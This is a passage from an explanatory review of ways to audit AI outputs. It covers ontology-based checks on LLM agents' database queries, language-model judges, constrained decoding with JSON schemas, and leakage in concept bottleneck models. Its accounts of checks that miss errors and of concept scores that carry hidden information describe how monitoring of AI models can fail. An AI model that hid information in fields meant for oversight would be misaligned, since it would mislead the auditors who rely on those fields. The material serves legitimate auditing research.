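The check based on the expert-written ontology flagged about 100 wrong answers and 480 right ones, so 17.1 percent of its flags fell on wrong answers. Flagging answers at random would be expected to give 15.5 percent, the share of all answers that were wrong. The difference of 1.6 points has a 95 percent interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the check may have been no better than chance.

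The share of flags that fall on wrong answers depends on three numbers, the catch rate c, the false-alarm rate f and the share of answers that are wrong, w:

c·w / (c·w + f·(1 − w))

With c at 18.9 percent and f at 16.8 percent, the share of flags that are correct is always close to w. If half the answers had been wrong, 53 percent of the flags would have been correct, only slightly better than guessing. A flag from this check should therefore hardly change an auditor's opinion of an answer.

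The flags from the data-derived and masked ontologies were more reliable, but each ontology caught fewer than one wrong answer in ten. The three drafts written with real names varied widely, even though the same model wrote them from the same summary. Two were cautious, and one flagged a quarter of all right answers. The masked drafts were nearly interchangeable. They kept almost 90 percent of the domains and ranges in the data-derived ontology and added none of their own, so the language model had mostly copied the patterns it was shown.

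Results for individual models suggest that the expert-written check works worst for the strongest agents. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, and the check flagged 30.2 percent of its wrong answers and 19.2 percent of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6 percent correctly, and the check flagged 7.1 percent of its wrong answers and 17.4 percent of its right ones. Sonnet gave fewer than 30 wrong answers, so the 7.1 percent figure is very uncertain.

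The team had tried to make the questions harder than this, revising the more complex ones in up to two rounds with the aim that Sonnet would get 50 to 80 percent of them right. On 170 human-written questions for UniProt, Sonnet got only 11.8 percent right, and the expert-written check did better there. It flagged 34.3 percent of the wrong answers and 11.7 percent of the right ones, and its flags were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than chance. But on 101 human-written questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, the check flagged 41.8 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 41.7 percent of its right ones. Both false-alarm rates are based on very few right answers.

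### Planted faults

The agents made too few errors to test the checks thoroughly, so Orzechowski and colleagues also planted faults in correct queries. They might replace a class with one that doesn't exist, or a maximum with a minimum.

| Planted fault | Number | Returned nothing | Expert-written catch rate | Data-derived catch rate | Masked catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
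| Swap for an item of another type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap for a constant of the same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 245 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the Dublin example, replacing Dublin with Lima would be a same-type swap, and returning the youngest person instead of the oldest would be a change of meaning. The checks caught very few of the same-type swaps and none of the changes of meaning. The language model's draft 3 caught 25.7 percent of the changes of meaning, but it also flagged 29.4 percent of the 3,630 correct queries.

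The checks look far better on the other two types of fault, but so does flagging every query that returned nothing, which needs no ontology. Overall, that rule caught 79.2 percent of the planted faults and never flagged a correct query. No ontology caught as many on its own. The expert-written one caught 60.1 percent and flagged 15.0 percent of the correct queries.

The empty-result rule caught only 2.5 percent of the errors in the agents' real answers. An agent that gets an empty result can notice the problem and try again before it answers, so the errors that remain tend to involve plausible results. Planted faults are therefore a poor guide to how many real errors a check will catch. They are more useful for comparing checks on a known type of fault and for counting false alarms on queries known to be correct.

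Two of the registered claims concerned these faults. With all questions weighted equally, the expert-written ontology flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the data-derived ontology did, and 15.7 points more than the masked ontologies did. Both differences were well above the team's five-point threshold for a difference that mattered.

### Why the checks flagged right answers

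Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the expert-written ontology's rules in stages:

| Rules in force | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Classes, domains and ranges | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All rules, including that every term must be declared | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Class rules alone raised few false alarms but caught almost no errors. Flags based on domains and ranges were no more accurate than random ones. Disjointness, which made it possible to derive a contradiction about Dublin's birthday, added nothing here. UniProt's ontology declares only seven pairs of classes disjoint, and no answer broke only a disjointness rule.

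Two annotators then examined 32 false alarms from four databases. They agreed that 17 came from terms the ontology didn't declare and 11 from a closed-world reading. Only eight of the 32 involved UniProt, so the proportions for UniProt may differ.

Undeclared terms are an old problem in web data, but here the publishers did not declare terms they used themselves. Rhea's ontology omits four relations that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in Rhea's data. Any correct query that needs one of these relations triggers a false alarm. The check on Rhea flagged between 23 and 63 percent of correct answers, depending on the model.

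A closed-world check can raise a false alarm when, for example, someone was born in a Dublin maternity hospital. The ontology requires a birthplace to be a place, but the database records this one only as a hospital. The check reports an error even though the answer and everything in the database are correct.

UniProt's ontology also contradicts its data outright. It declares that the values of one relation, "maximum", are floating-point numbers, but all 139 are integers, which OWL treats as a different type. It allows five other relations only one value per item, but thousands of items have two. But the annotators attributed none of the 32 false alarms to these contradictions, which suggests that omissions cause far more false alarms.

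In a private database in the study, 94.2 percent of the statements used identifiers that differed from the ontology's, mostly because somebody had renamed the terms. The check flagged more than half of the correct answers from each of the six models that gave enough correct answers to measure. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to their new names, these false-alarm rates rose to between 70 and 85 percent. One possible reason is that the ontology's other rules now applied to data they didn't fit.

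Emonet, Bolleman and colleagues, the Swiss group that runs a question-answering service for UniProt, had anticipated some of this. In *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs* (2024), they explain that they derived their check from the data because a database may not use everything in its ontology. A check based on the ontology would then pass queries that can't return anything, because they use relations that never appear in the data. Rhea has the opposite mismatch. Its data uses relations that its ontology doesn't declare, so a check based on the ontology will flag queries that work.

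The check did a poor job of finding the agents' errors but was quite good at finding errors in the ontology. An auditor can trace each of these false alarms to a missing or wrong statement, which the publisher can then fix. Adding four declarations to Rhea's ontology would presumably remove a large share of its false alarms. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers compare the ontology with a summary of the data before each release.

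### A language model as judge

The main alternative is to have a language model read the question, the query, the results and the answer, and decide whether the answer is right. It can notice when a query retrieves the youngest person but the question was about the oldest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each caught about 98 percent of the planted faults they judged, including all 41 changes of meaning, and had false-alarm rates between 11 and 12 percent.

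On real answers, where each agent's own model served as the judge, the catch rate was 40.3 percent, still twice that of the expert-written ontology, with a similar false-alarm rate of 16.2 percent. The catch rate probably fell from 98 percent because some of these judges were much weaker models than Sonnet and because each was looking for mistakes that the same model had just made. A model that misreads a question when answering it may well misread it again when judging the answer.

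Earlier models detected some kinds of error in database queries far more often than others. *NL2SQL-BUGS* (2025) describes a test of six models on about 2,000 queries in SQL, the standard language for ordinary databases. Each model detected between 58 and 83 percent of the errors in which a query sorted its results in the wrong direction, but at most 12 percent of those in which part of the query was missing.

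Mechanical checks that test more than types can also find errors of meaning that a language-model judge misses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) examines language models that translate mathematical statements into a formal language. On one dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 translations that were labeled correct in the dataset, and experts found defects in all of them. Across the datasets, a language-model judge missed many of the defects that the numerical check found. The ontology checks on UniProt's queries did not include a comparable test of a query's meaning.

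### What happens after a flag

A false alarm does little harm if the agent looks at its answer again and keeps it. Orzechowski and colleagues counted what one retry did to the flagged answers:

| Check | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written ontology | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 3 | 1 |
| Language-model judge | 40 | 83 |

The judge found twice as many errors as the expert-written ontology, but acting on its flags made the answers worse overall. When the judge flagged a right answer, the agent replaced that answer with a wrong one about 18 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when the expert-written ontology raised the false alarm. The agents also received the judge's reasons, and an argument about what a question means may be harder to dismiss than a report of an undeclared term, though the study did not test this explanation.

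*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that repeatedly check and correct their own work. They became worse at recognising right answers with each round, and the right answers they broke outnumbered the wrong ones they fixed. This may be avoidable. *ErrorLLM* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to recognise types of SQL error improved the queries of two other systems without breaking any correct ones.

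A judge may therefore be more useful to a human reviewer than to the agent. About a third of its flags were on wrong answers, compared with a sixth of the flags from the expert-written ontology. The reviewer would still have to read the query, because the judge may give a mistaken reason even when the flag is right.

When the expert-written ontology flagged an answer, most of the benefit apparently came from giving the agent a second try. Agents that received only a general request to check the answer again repaired about 20 of the flagged answers and spoiled about one, compared with 28 repaired after the ontology's specific message. In the registered comparison, which looked at accuracy after the retry, the specific message had no detectable advantage.

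Retries can also hide errors. Emonet and colleagues tested their check on 13 questions, three times each. With the small model GPT-4o mini, adding the check halved the number of empty results, from 18 to 9. But results that differed from the expected ones rose from 7 to 18, and matching results fell from 13 to 11. The model's average score stayed the same, but its users were arguably worse off, since a wrong result is harder to notice than an empty one. The test was small and the model is now old. With GPT-4o, matching results rose from 33 to 34.

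The same group's later system, described in *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025), still includes a check of this kind and scores lower without it. In one example, a query uses "label" where the data has none, the check suggests "comment", and the model makes the change. Smeros and colleagues note that a query that passes the check may still not mean what the user asked. In the 2026 study, their check flagged 5.5 percent of wrong answers and 6.5 percent of right ones.

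### Showing the agent the ontology first

Developers can also put an ontology in the agent's instructions so that it makes fewer mistakes in the first place. This helped weak models most. Gemma's accuracy rose from 15.7 percent to 44.4 percent with the expert-written ontology and to 52.7 percent with the data-derived one, while Sonnet's hardly changed. Across all seven models, accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher with the data-derived ontology than with the expert-written one. The team had registered this difference as a claim and confirmed it, but it did not recur on Rhea.

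The strongest models need little help partly because they already know the vocabulary. Without access to the database, Sonnet wrote queries that returned exactly the right answer for 53.7 percent of the UniProt questions and 46 percent of the Rhea questions. The Rhea figure fell to 1.1 percent after the team replaced Rhea's names with meaningless ones. By McDermott's test, agents that could explore the database also relied heavily on names. Replacing the names lowered Sonnet's accuracy on Rhea from 96 to 68 percent and that of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 92 to 30 percent.

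Sonnet answered every question correctly on the private database, which it is unlikely to have seen in training, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. A strong model may be able to work out how a database is organised from readable names alone.

An ontology is less useful for checking an agent's answers if the agent has already read it. The expert-written check caught a 14.3-point smaller share of wrong answers when agents had read the expert-written ontology than when they had read the data-derived one. The data-derived check caught a 4.8-point smaller share when agents had read the data-derived ontology than when they had read the expert-written one. The agents had presumably learned to avoid the mistakes that the ontology covers, so the remaining mistakes were ones it doesn't cover. Protein predictors trained to satisfy the Gene Ontology's rules create the same problem for an auditor.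 This study measured the problem in agents, though only in an exploratory analysis.

It is therefore better to use different ontologies for instructions and checking. A retry raised accuracy on UniProt by one point on average when the data-derived ontology was in the instructions and the expert-written one was the check, but it lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy by 3.8 points on a database about a company.

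### How far the comparison is fair

The planted faults gave the data-derived ontology two advantages. Orzechowski and colleagues built it from the same database on which they tested the queries, so it could not flag any pattern that occurs there at least five times. They also used its record of which terms occur together to choose the swaps between types, so nearly all of these swaps produced patterns that were absent from the ontology and easy to flag. Its lead over the expert-written ontology came from swaps between distantly related terms, and the two performed about equally on closely related ones.

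Rules derived from data also inherit the data's mistakes. A rule that accepts whatever occurs five times would have accepted the bird genes annotated to development in the womb, an error that the Gene Ontology's expert-written rules exposed. The 2026 study could not reveal this weakness because it counted an answer as right if it matched the database.

Smeros and colleagues found an extreme case in a test based on DBpedia. The official query for the country with the highest population returned Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. Their system's query excluded the village by searching only among countries, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data wrongly classifies as a country.

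The ontologies written by language models did well only when the model was strong. Those by Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 10.3 percent of the correct queries on average when it could see the real names, while those by two open-weight models flagged about 60 percent. Each Opus ontology cost less than a dollar, so a publisher can generate several and test them on correct queries before using any.

The registered results apply only to UniProt and to questions from seven templates. The expert-written ontology also had the most false alarms on most of the other databases, but those comparisons were exploratory, and nobody outside the team can reproduce the ones on the private database.

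### The Ontology-based Query Check

An earlier experiment seems to contradict all this. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) introduced the Ontology-based Query Check, which tests a query against eight rules. One rule, for example, requires the query's relations to fit their declared domains and ranges. If the query breaks a rule, a language model receives an explanation and tries to repair the query. The developers, who worked for the software vendor data.world, reported that this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 42.9 to 72.6 percent.

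The lower figure exaggerates the gain because it counts only correct answers that passed the check on the first attempt. With the same instructions and no check, GPT-4 scored 54.2 percent, so the improvement was closer to 18 points than 30.

The developers gave no false-alarm rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If GPT-4 did equally well in both runs, 54.2 percent of its answers were right but only 42.9 percent were both right and unflagged, so the check flagged about 21 percent of the right answers. Orzechowski and colleagues measured a similar rate when they applied the first six rules to UniProt, where the check flagged 22.1 percent of right answers and 34.8 percent of wrong ones.

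With all eight rules, the Query Check flagged about 90 percent of both. The other two rules reject queries that return identifiers instead of readable values, which makes sense for a business user who wants a customer's name. In the UniProt study, the agents had to submit identifiers, so these rules flagged nearly everything. That result is due to the task and is not evidence against the Query Check in its original setting.

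Even with a false-alarm rate of about 21 percent, the Query Check could have raised GPT-4's accuracy considerably. Almost half of GPT-4's answers were wrong, compared with 15.5 percent of the answers that Orzechowski and colleagues checked, so there were about three times as many errors to repair. False alarms also do little harm as long as the model usually keeps its right answers. The expert-written check on UniProt also repaired more answers than it spoiled, but the gain was only about half a point because fewer answers were wrong to begin with.

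The Query Check's ontology probably fitted its data better as well. The questions came from *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), which concerns an insurance database. The benchmark's developers wrote an ontology and mappings that translate the database's tables into the ontology's terms. Data produced this way should contain few relations that the ontology doesn't declare, and undeclared relations were the most common cause of false alarms in the 2026 audit. The data in UniProt and Rhea, by contrast, have had years to diverge from their ontologies.

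## Structured outputs and concept bottlenecks: named fields for a learned model

The checks on UniProt ran after an agent had written its query, but developers can also build named fields into the way a learned model produces its answer. With structured output, software forces a language model to write its answer into fields declared by a developer. A concept bottleneck model, usually an image classifier, first scores a list of named concepts and then computes its answer only from those scores. Both methods give an auditor something readable, but a field's name is not evidence of what the model has put in it.

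### How a schema constrains a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a program picks each token according to the model's probabilities. If a user asks for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, the model may add an introductory sentence or omit a bracket, and software will then fail to read the output.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how constrained decoding prevents this:

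1. A developer supplies a schema for the output.
2. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of characters fit it.
3. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the program picks from the rest.

Suppose the schema has a single numeric field called "value". The output can begin with an opening brace, but after `{"val` a second opening brace would break the grammar, so its probability is zero. When the model reaches the field's value, it can write digits but not a word.

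In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a GPT-4 model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40 percent of the time. A GPT-4o model from August 2024, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas, reached 93 percent, and constrained decoding raised this to 100 percent. Even with constrained decoding, the output can fail to match the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit halfway through a record. OpenAI also warned that the values in a valid record could still be wrong.

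Other software did not always enforce the whole schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects, and tested six constrained-decoding engines. In one set of schemas, each with 100 to 500 fields, OpenAI's engine accepted only 9 percent, but its output fitted every schema it accepted. The engine XGrammar accepted 69 percent, and its output fitted only about two in five of those. In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 groups, while another engine, Guidance, did so in one. The project behind Guidance hosts the benchmark, and all these engines may have improved since. An auditor who hears that a system's output is "schema-constrained" should still run a validator on it.

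Without enforcement, even strong models can fail to follow very large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that none of the leading models it tested produced valid output for financial reports with 369 fields.

### A valid record with the wrong drug

*Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) prints a schema for prescriptions in which quantities are numbers and the name of the drug can be any text. A simplified schema of this kind might produce the following record:

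| Field | What the schema allows | Doctor's note | Model's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug_name | Any text | hydralazine | hydroxyzine |
| strength_mg | A number | 25 | 25 |
| times_per_day | A whole number | 3 | 3 |
| form | tablet, capsule or liquid | tablet | tablet |
| reason | Any text | high blood pressure | high blood pressure |

The record fits the schema but names the wrong drug. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching and anxiety. The grammar contains no information about the doctor's note, so it cannot rule out the wrong name. A stricter schema that accepted only drugs the hospital stocks would exclude misspelled and invented names, but the hospital presumably stocks hydroxyzine too.

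Doses have the same problem. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in AI-written clinical text, counts wrong drug names and doses among the most dangerous errors. In its example, a model rewrites "aspirin 81 mg" as "aspirin 325 mg". A schema that requires the dose to be a number accepts either.

A schema can guarantee a record's form, its value types and, where the developer lists them, its permitted values. An ontology adds what the values refer to and what follows from them. It might state that hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, that no antihistamine treats high blood pressure, and that a prescribed drug treats the recorded reason. A reasoner could then derive a contradiction from a record that lists hydroxyzine as prescribed for high blood pressure. Semantically Speaking's *Structure Is Not Grounding*, a newsletter article from a firm that sells ontology work, illustrates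 the distinction with a staff database. A schema can require every employee record to contain an identifier, while an ontology can represent what kind of thing an employee is and what follows from being one.

JSON schemas can do some of what an ontology does, because they can contain if-then rules. A developer could write a rule that rejects hydroxyzine whenever the reason is high blood pressure. But they would also need to list every other antihistamine, whereas a reasoner can apply one statement about antihistamines to all of them.

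The ontology would not catch every wrong drug either. If the model had written "captopril", the record would pass, because captopril does treat high blood pressure and also comes in 25 mg tablets. An auditor would find the error only by comparing the record with the doctor's note. The ontology's rule could also raise false alarms, since doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for purposes that no reference work lists.

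Developers often add a few rules without building an ontology. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a database of information that software extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Its checks flag physical examinations marked "Normal" that contain abnormal findings. This rule compares two fields, so it can find an error even when each field is valid by itself.

### Whether forced formats harm reasoning

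Constrained decoding would be a poor safeguard if it caused errors that the schema couldn't detect. *Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that five models generally did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a fixed format. In "JSON mode", which produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at joining the last letters of four names. Every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before doing any of the reasoning.

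Some of the other losses may also have had simple causes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent on school maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON, but 23 percent when the prompt also specified a schema. Tam and colleagues report that about 60 percent of Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors. On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, probably because the format discouraged answers that weren't on the list.

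In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the free and structured versions used different prompts. One prompt for the letter task told the model "You must use the tool" without mentioning JSON or describing a tool. Kurt wrote better prompts, enforced a schema on one of the same models, Llama 3 8B, and got slightly higher scores than with free text on all three reasoning tasks, including 77 percent versus 73 on the letter task. Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops structured generation, but his criticism of the prompts is easy to verify.

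Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. If the answer consists of T tokens, its probability under the constraint is

P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens at that step on the way to the correct answer. No Z exceeds 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the correct answer's probability.

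For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question with a single letter might give the correct letter, B, a probability of 50 percent and a wrong letter, C, 30 percent, with the other 20 percent on tokens that aren't permitted letters. Z is then 0.8, and enforcement raises B to 62.5 percent and C to 37.5 percent. The fifth of answers that would have been visibly malformed now look fine, but more answers are wrong in a way that a validator can't detect.

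The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the reasoning before the answer is the same in both cases. A format often changes the reasoning, particularly if the model has to reason inside a JSON field. Nguyen and colleagues found that models could do worse when reasoning this way than when reasoning freely. But with the same prompt and format, enforcing the format gave the open models they tested equal or better results. The most consistent gains came from restricting the possible answers, for instance to exactly four letters in the letter task.

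*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking a model for a format from that of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and often improved. But the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell sharply when the software enforced formats other than JSON, with a 59-point drop on maths problems in XML.

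*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Asking three models for JSON lowered their scores little or not at all, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, on 200 problems from a well-known set of school maths questions. Yet Geng and colleagues had found that enforcement raised the same model's score on that set from 80.1 percent to as much as 83.8 percent. Differences in prompts, schemas or software may explain the conflict, so a developer can't assume that a result from one set-up applies to another.

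Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a version in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 15 to 39 percent. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so the problem probably matters most for small models that run on phones and laptops.

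### Valid records with wrong values

Even if enforcement did no harm, a high rate of valid output would be weak evidence that the values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract information into JSON from text versions of Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.9 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were correct and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct.

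Part of this gap comes from strict marking. "United States" scored zero where the answer key had "American", as did correct items listed in a different order. Other errors were real, as when a model recorded "25 to 35" from a meeting about a new product whose target market was people aged 15 to 35. Meeting transcripts were by far the hardest material, with at most 23.7 percent of values correct. Enforcing the schema on transcripts changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in the three models tested. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are dated.

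*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, and Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested a small model on 200 requests to schedule a meeting:

| Task | Model | Schema enforced | Fits the schema | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 100% | 83.0% |
| Taking orders | GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 100% | 81.3% |
| Taking orders | Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 100% | 2.0% |
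| Scheduling meetings | Qwen2.5 1.5B | No | 100% | 91.5% |
| Scheduling meetings | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Yes | 100% | 48.0% |

A report that gave only the share of valid records would show no difference between these rows. Gemma also accepted 41.7 percent of the orders in a way the test classed as unsafe.

In Ray's test, enforcement nearly halved the share of correct requests even though every record had already been valid without it. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the duration wrong. One user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model recorded 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept. A developer who wanted a maximum of 120 minutes would be safer applying it after the model has finished, because a violation would then reveal the error. If the maximum were in the schema, the decoder would steer the model to some other number, which might also be wrong.

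Constrained decoding does correct some values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Two of them had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Enforcing the schema turned the prices into numbers, and the amounts were correct. Enforcement could not fix a misunderstood instruction. One task required the model to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model only ever did the search, which passed because the schema required at least one action. Another model included both actions under enforcement, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

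Chavan's study is small, but larger studies show the same division between form and content. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) found many apparent errors in schema-valid records, especially in tasks that required extracting information or answering compliance questions. An automatic scorer flagged these errors and people have not yet confirmed them, so the paper does not treat its figures as true error rates.

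### Predicting concepts before the answer

Structured output constrains what a model writes but not how it arrives at the answer. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a design that does both. They tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, g is a neural network that gives each named concept a score, ĉ is the list of scores, and f computes the answer ŷ from that list alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer might be how severe the patient's arthritis is.

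Suppose the model gives bone spurs a score of 0.1 and concludes that the arthritis is mild. A radiologist who can see spurs in the image changes the score to 1, and the second stage recalculates the answer, perhaps to "moderate". Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It lets a doctor correct the step that went wrong and keep the rest, rather than only reject the answer, as with an ordinary image classifier.

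How well this works depends partly on training. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two methods. In independent training, developers train g to predict the concepts and separately train f on the true, human-labelled concepts. In joint training, they train g and f together to reduce a combination of concept errors and answer errors. Koh and colleagues found that the training method affected both accuracy and how much interventions helped.

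### Leakage

Joint training rewards the first stage for encoding more in a score than its name suggests. For example, a model that has to tell crows from ravens might have "black wings" as its only concept. Both species have black wings, so the true value is always 1. If half the photographs show crows and half show ravens, a model that used only this value could do no better than guess.

During training, however, the first stage might start to give ravens a score of 0.95 and crows 0.75. Both scores mean "yes, black wings", so the concept is still correct for every bird. The second stage can learn that anything above 0.85 is a raven, which lets the model identify every bird correctly. Researchers call this leakage. An auditor would see that the concepts and answers were all correct, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model recognises the species by the colour of their wings.

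Leakage also means that correcting a concept score can make the model's answer wrong. If an ornithologist sees that a crow's wings are definitely black and corrects the black-wings score from 0.75 to 1, the model will misclassify the bird as a raven. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that interventions can lower accuracy for this reason.

The same paper measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. The bird model is 100 percent accurate where only 50 percent should be possible, so its leakage is 50 points. Some real concept bottleneck models have exceeded this limit too, which shows that their answers depend on more than the named concepts.

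*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses mutual information instead. A score leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ, Y) > I(C, Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct answer. The true value of "black wings" carries no information about the species, while the model's score carries one bit, enough to decide between two equally likely birds. A score can also leak information about other concepts. For instance, a score for wing colour might contain information about the shape of the beak.

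*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the average leakage about the task for four designs, on a scale where zero means none:

| Design | Leakage about the task |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings, which give each concept a list of numbers | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 |

The energy-based model scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information. That makes it look like the best design by a wide margin, so an auditor needs to test both for leakage and for whether the model uses its concepts. These results come from a single training run, so the small differences between the other designs may not be reliable.

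### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage sees it. *Measuring What Matters* did not include this design, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses it as "hard" concepts. The crow and the raven would both get a 1, which would remove the hidden signal but also leave the model unable to tell them apart.

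That loss of accuracy is useful to an auditor because it shows that the list of concepts is incomplete. Someone could then add "wedge-shaped tail", which ravens have and crows don't, but experts would have to think of the concept and label photographs for it. If nobody does, some leakage may be worth tolerating, because restricting the second stage to the bottleneck alone can make the model much less accurate, as *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes.

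Other remedies try to keep more of the accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add concepts that the network learns without being given names for them. These carry extra information that would otherwise leak into the named concepts, but people can no longer read that part of the bottleneck. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead limits which concepts can affect one another and the answer. This reduces leakage and makes the model more like an ontology, because a person can read and dispute the permitted connections.

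*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that discourages the scores from carrying unnecessary information. When the researchers simulated a user correcting one group of concepts after another, accuracy rose with every group, whereas a model with heavy leakage can get worse when corrected. The steady rise is good evidence that the model relied on the concepts in something like their intended sense, at least on the data tested.

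*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions several methods in which language models propose and refine concepts for the list. A language model might well suggest tail shape for telling crows from ravens. This saves experts' time, but it doesn't prevent leakage, and someone still has to check that each concept's scores match its name.

A developer can also try to build a bottleneck with structured output, by requiring a language model to fill in fields such as "bone_spurs" before "severity". This resembles Koh's design, but the model still has access to the original report when it writes the severity, so nothing forces it to use the earlier fields. A real bottleneck would require a separate program or model to determine the severity from the fields alone.

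How much information a field can pass on depends on its type. Ten yes-or-no fields can pass on at most ten bits, and a model could encode extra information in them only by filling some in differently from what the report supports, which a reader might notice. A free-text field called "reasoning" could contain the answer itself.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read every field in a schema, but the fields list only what the model outputs, not the concepts it has learned. The model that wrote "hydroxyzine" has learned a great deal about drugs that no field shows. A concept bottleneck offers more because its list also covers everything the second stage can use, as long as no other information leaks through. But the first stage is still an ordinary neural network. It might detect a seabird's webbed feet from the water in the background, much as other image models recognised fish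 by the anglers' fingers.

Neither method checks consistency by default. A schema accepts "Normal" beside an abnormal finding unless someone has written a rule against it. The survey of concept-based models lists the assumption that concepts are independent as another weakness. A model might therefore score both "entirely black wings" and "entirely white wings" at 0.9. But because the concepts have names, a developer could add a disjointness rule to flag the contradiction. With ordinary activations, the developer would first have to find out which ones represented wing colour.

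Named fields help most with checking correctness. A reviewer still has to look at the doctor's note or the X-ray, but can check one value at a time and see where errors cluster. Ray could trace almost all the failed meeting requests to the duration, which gives a developer a much better idea of what to fix than a low overall score does.

Software that receives a structured output will act on its fields, so a calendar will block out 180 minutes if the record contains that number. It is less clear whether the model used its own "reasoning" field to reach the answer. An auditor can test this by changing a step in that field and having the model write the answer again. A similar test for a concept bottleneck is to replace its scores with the true values. If this makes the answers worse, the model was using the scores for something other than what their names suggest.

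## Chess engines: removing named concepts and then looking for them

Stockfish, a free chess program that plays better than any human, once worked much like a concept bottleneck. It scored each position on named concepts, such as how freely the pieces could move, and added up the scores. Programmers wrote the rule for every score by hand, so the scores could not leak hidden information as learned scores can. Between 2020 and 2023 the developers replaced these concepts with a neural network, which made the program much stronger. Researchers have used the same concepts to find out what such networks learn.

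Anyone could look up how the old evaluation defined "mobility", and changing that definition changed how the program played. The evaluation was still not a formal ontology. It had no class hierarchy and no reasoner, and its concepts could not contradict each other because each one only contributed a number.

### A position as a sum of terms

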